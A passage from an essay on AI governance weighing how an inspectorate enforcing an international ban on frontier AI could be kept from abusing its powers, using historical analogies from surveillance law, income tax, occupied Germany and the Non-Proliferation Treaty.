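Since the danger that enforcement adds could decide the question, supporters of a ban have good reason to design an inspectorate that is hard to abuse. They could first give it a narrow mandate, limited to large clusters and training runs, with no right to share anything else it learns. But governments tend to stretch such limits. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress let investigators demand business records in terrorism cases. The National Security Agency later relied on that law to collect the phone records of huge numbers of Americans who were not suspected of anything, and Congress stopped it only in 2015, two years after a leak revealed the programme. AI inspectors would have a better justification for expanding their powers, because improved algorithms would make smaller clusters dangerous. The treaty could require national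 legislatures to approve any new powers, though they might act too slowly to keep up with improvements in algorithms.

An expiry date would force the inspectors to ask for their powers again, but legislators may agree each time. Britain introduced income tax in 1799 as a temporary measure to pay for a war, and the tax still lapses every year unless Parliament renews it, as it has every year since 1842. A politician who let an AI ban expire would take the blame for any disaster that followed, so she would have a strong reason to vote for renewal. If one great power refused to renew the ban, everyone would know when the race could restart, and laboratories would prepare for the kind of jump Belrose fears. Limits that loosened in small steps unless members voted to keep them would be safer than a single deadline.

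A ban can end when certain conditions are met instead of on a set date. PauseAI wants development to resume once there is broad technical and democratic agreement that people know how to build frontier AI safely. It acknowledges Bostrom's worry that fear of AI could grow until all AI development became taboo, and thinks that stating the conditions clearly in advance would help. But it also speaks of waiting until AI is provably safe, and nobody has proved that any general-purpose system is safe. A standard that high could accidentally make the ban permanent. If the standard were vaguer, officials could give in to industry pressure to lift the ban. The inspectors should not judge whether the conditions are met, because they would lose their jobs if the ban ended. A separate panel could publish its tests beforehand and give reasons for each decision, but the governments that appointed its members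 might still pressure them.

Having several powers inspect one another protects against a single corrupt inspectorate. American and Chinese officials would each be eager to catch the other country cheating. They would have much less reason to stop each other from bullying a third country such as Brazil, and both would gain if they quietly agreed to keep every other country out of AI. Adding India or the European Union to the council would make such a bargain harder to strike and to hide, but it would also make deadlock more likely. The four powers that occupied Germany after the Second World War governed it through a council that needed unanimity, and the council stopped working in 1948 when the Soviet representative walked out.

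A ban on AI should not exempt its enforcers. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, but it intended to keep its own bombs until the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. A ban on AI would meet the same suspicion if its enforcers kept a joint laboratory for safety research, because the few people in charge would have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralised projects unless they are necessary to reduce other risks, and PauseAI refuses to propose one because it would be "a single point of failure". Inspectors will be tempted to exempt themselves whenever they believe they need better AI to find people who are hiding AI, and the looser checks that the MIRI draft allows at military sites would make such an exemption easy to conceal.

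States outside the council need some way to resist it. They could have an independent court to hear complaints about inspections, and a guaranteed share of the computing power that remained legal. Without votes, though, they might get only promises. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them, and members that had them promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. In 1995, when the members had to decide whether to extend the treaty, they extended it indefinitely, and the states without weapons gave up their best means of pressing the nuclear powers to keep that promise. An AI treaty could preserve this leverage by requiring most countries outside the council to approve each renewal. But those countries could then threaten to end the ban unless they got trade deals or aid, and if the council refused and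 they followed through, the ban would end for everyone.
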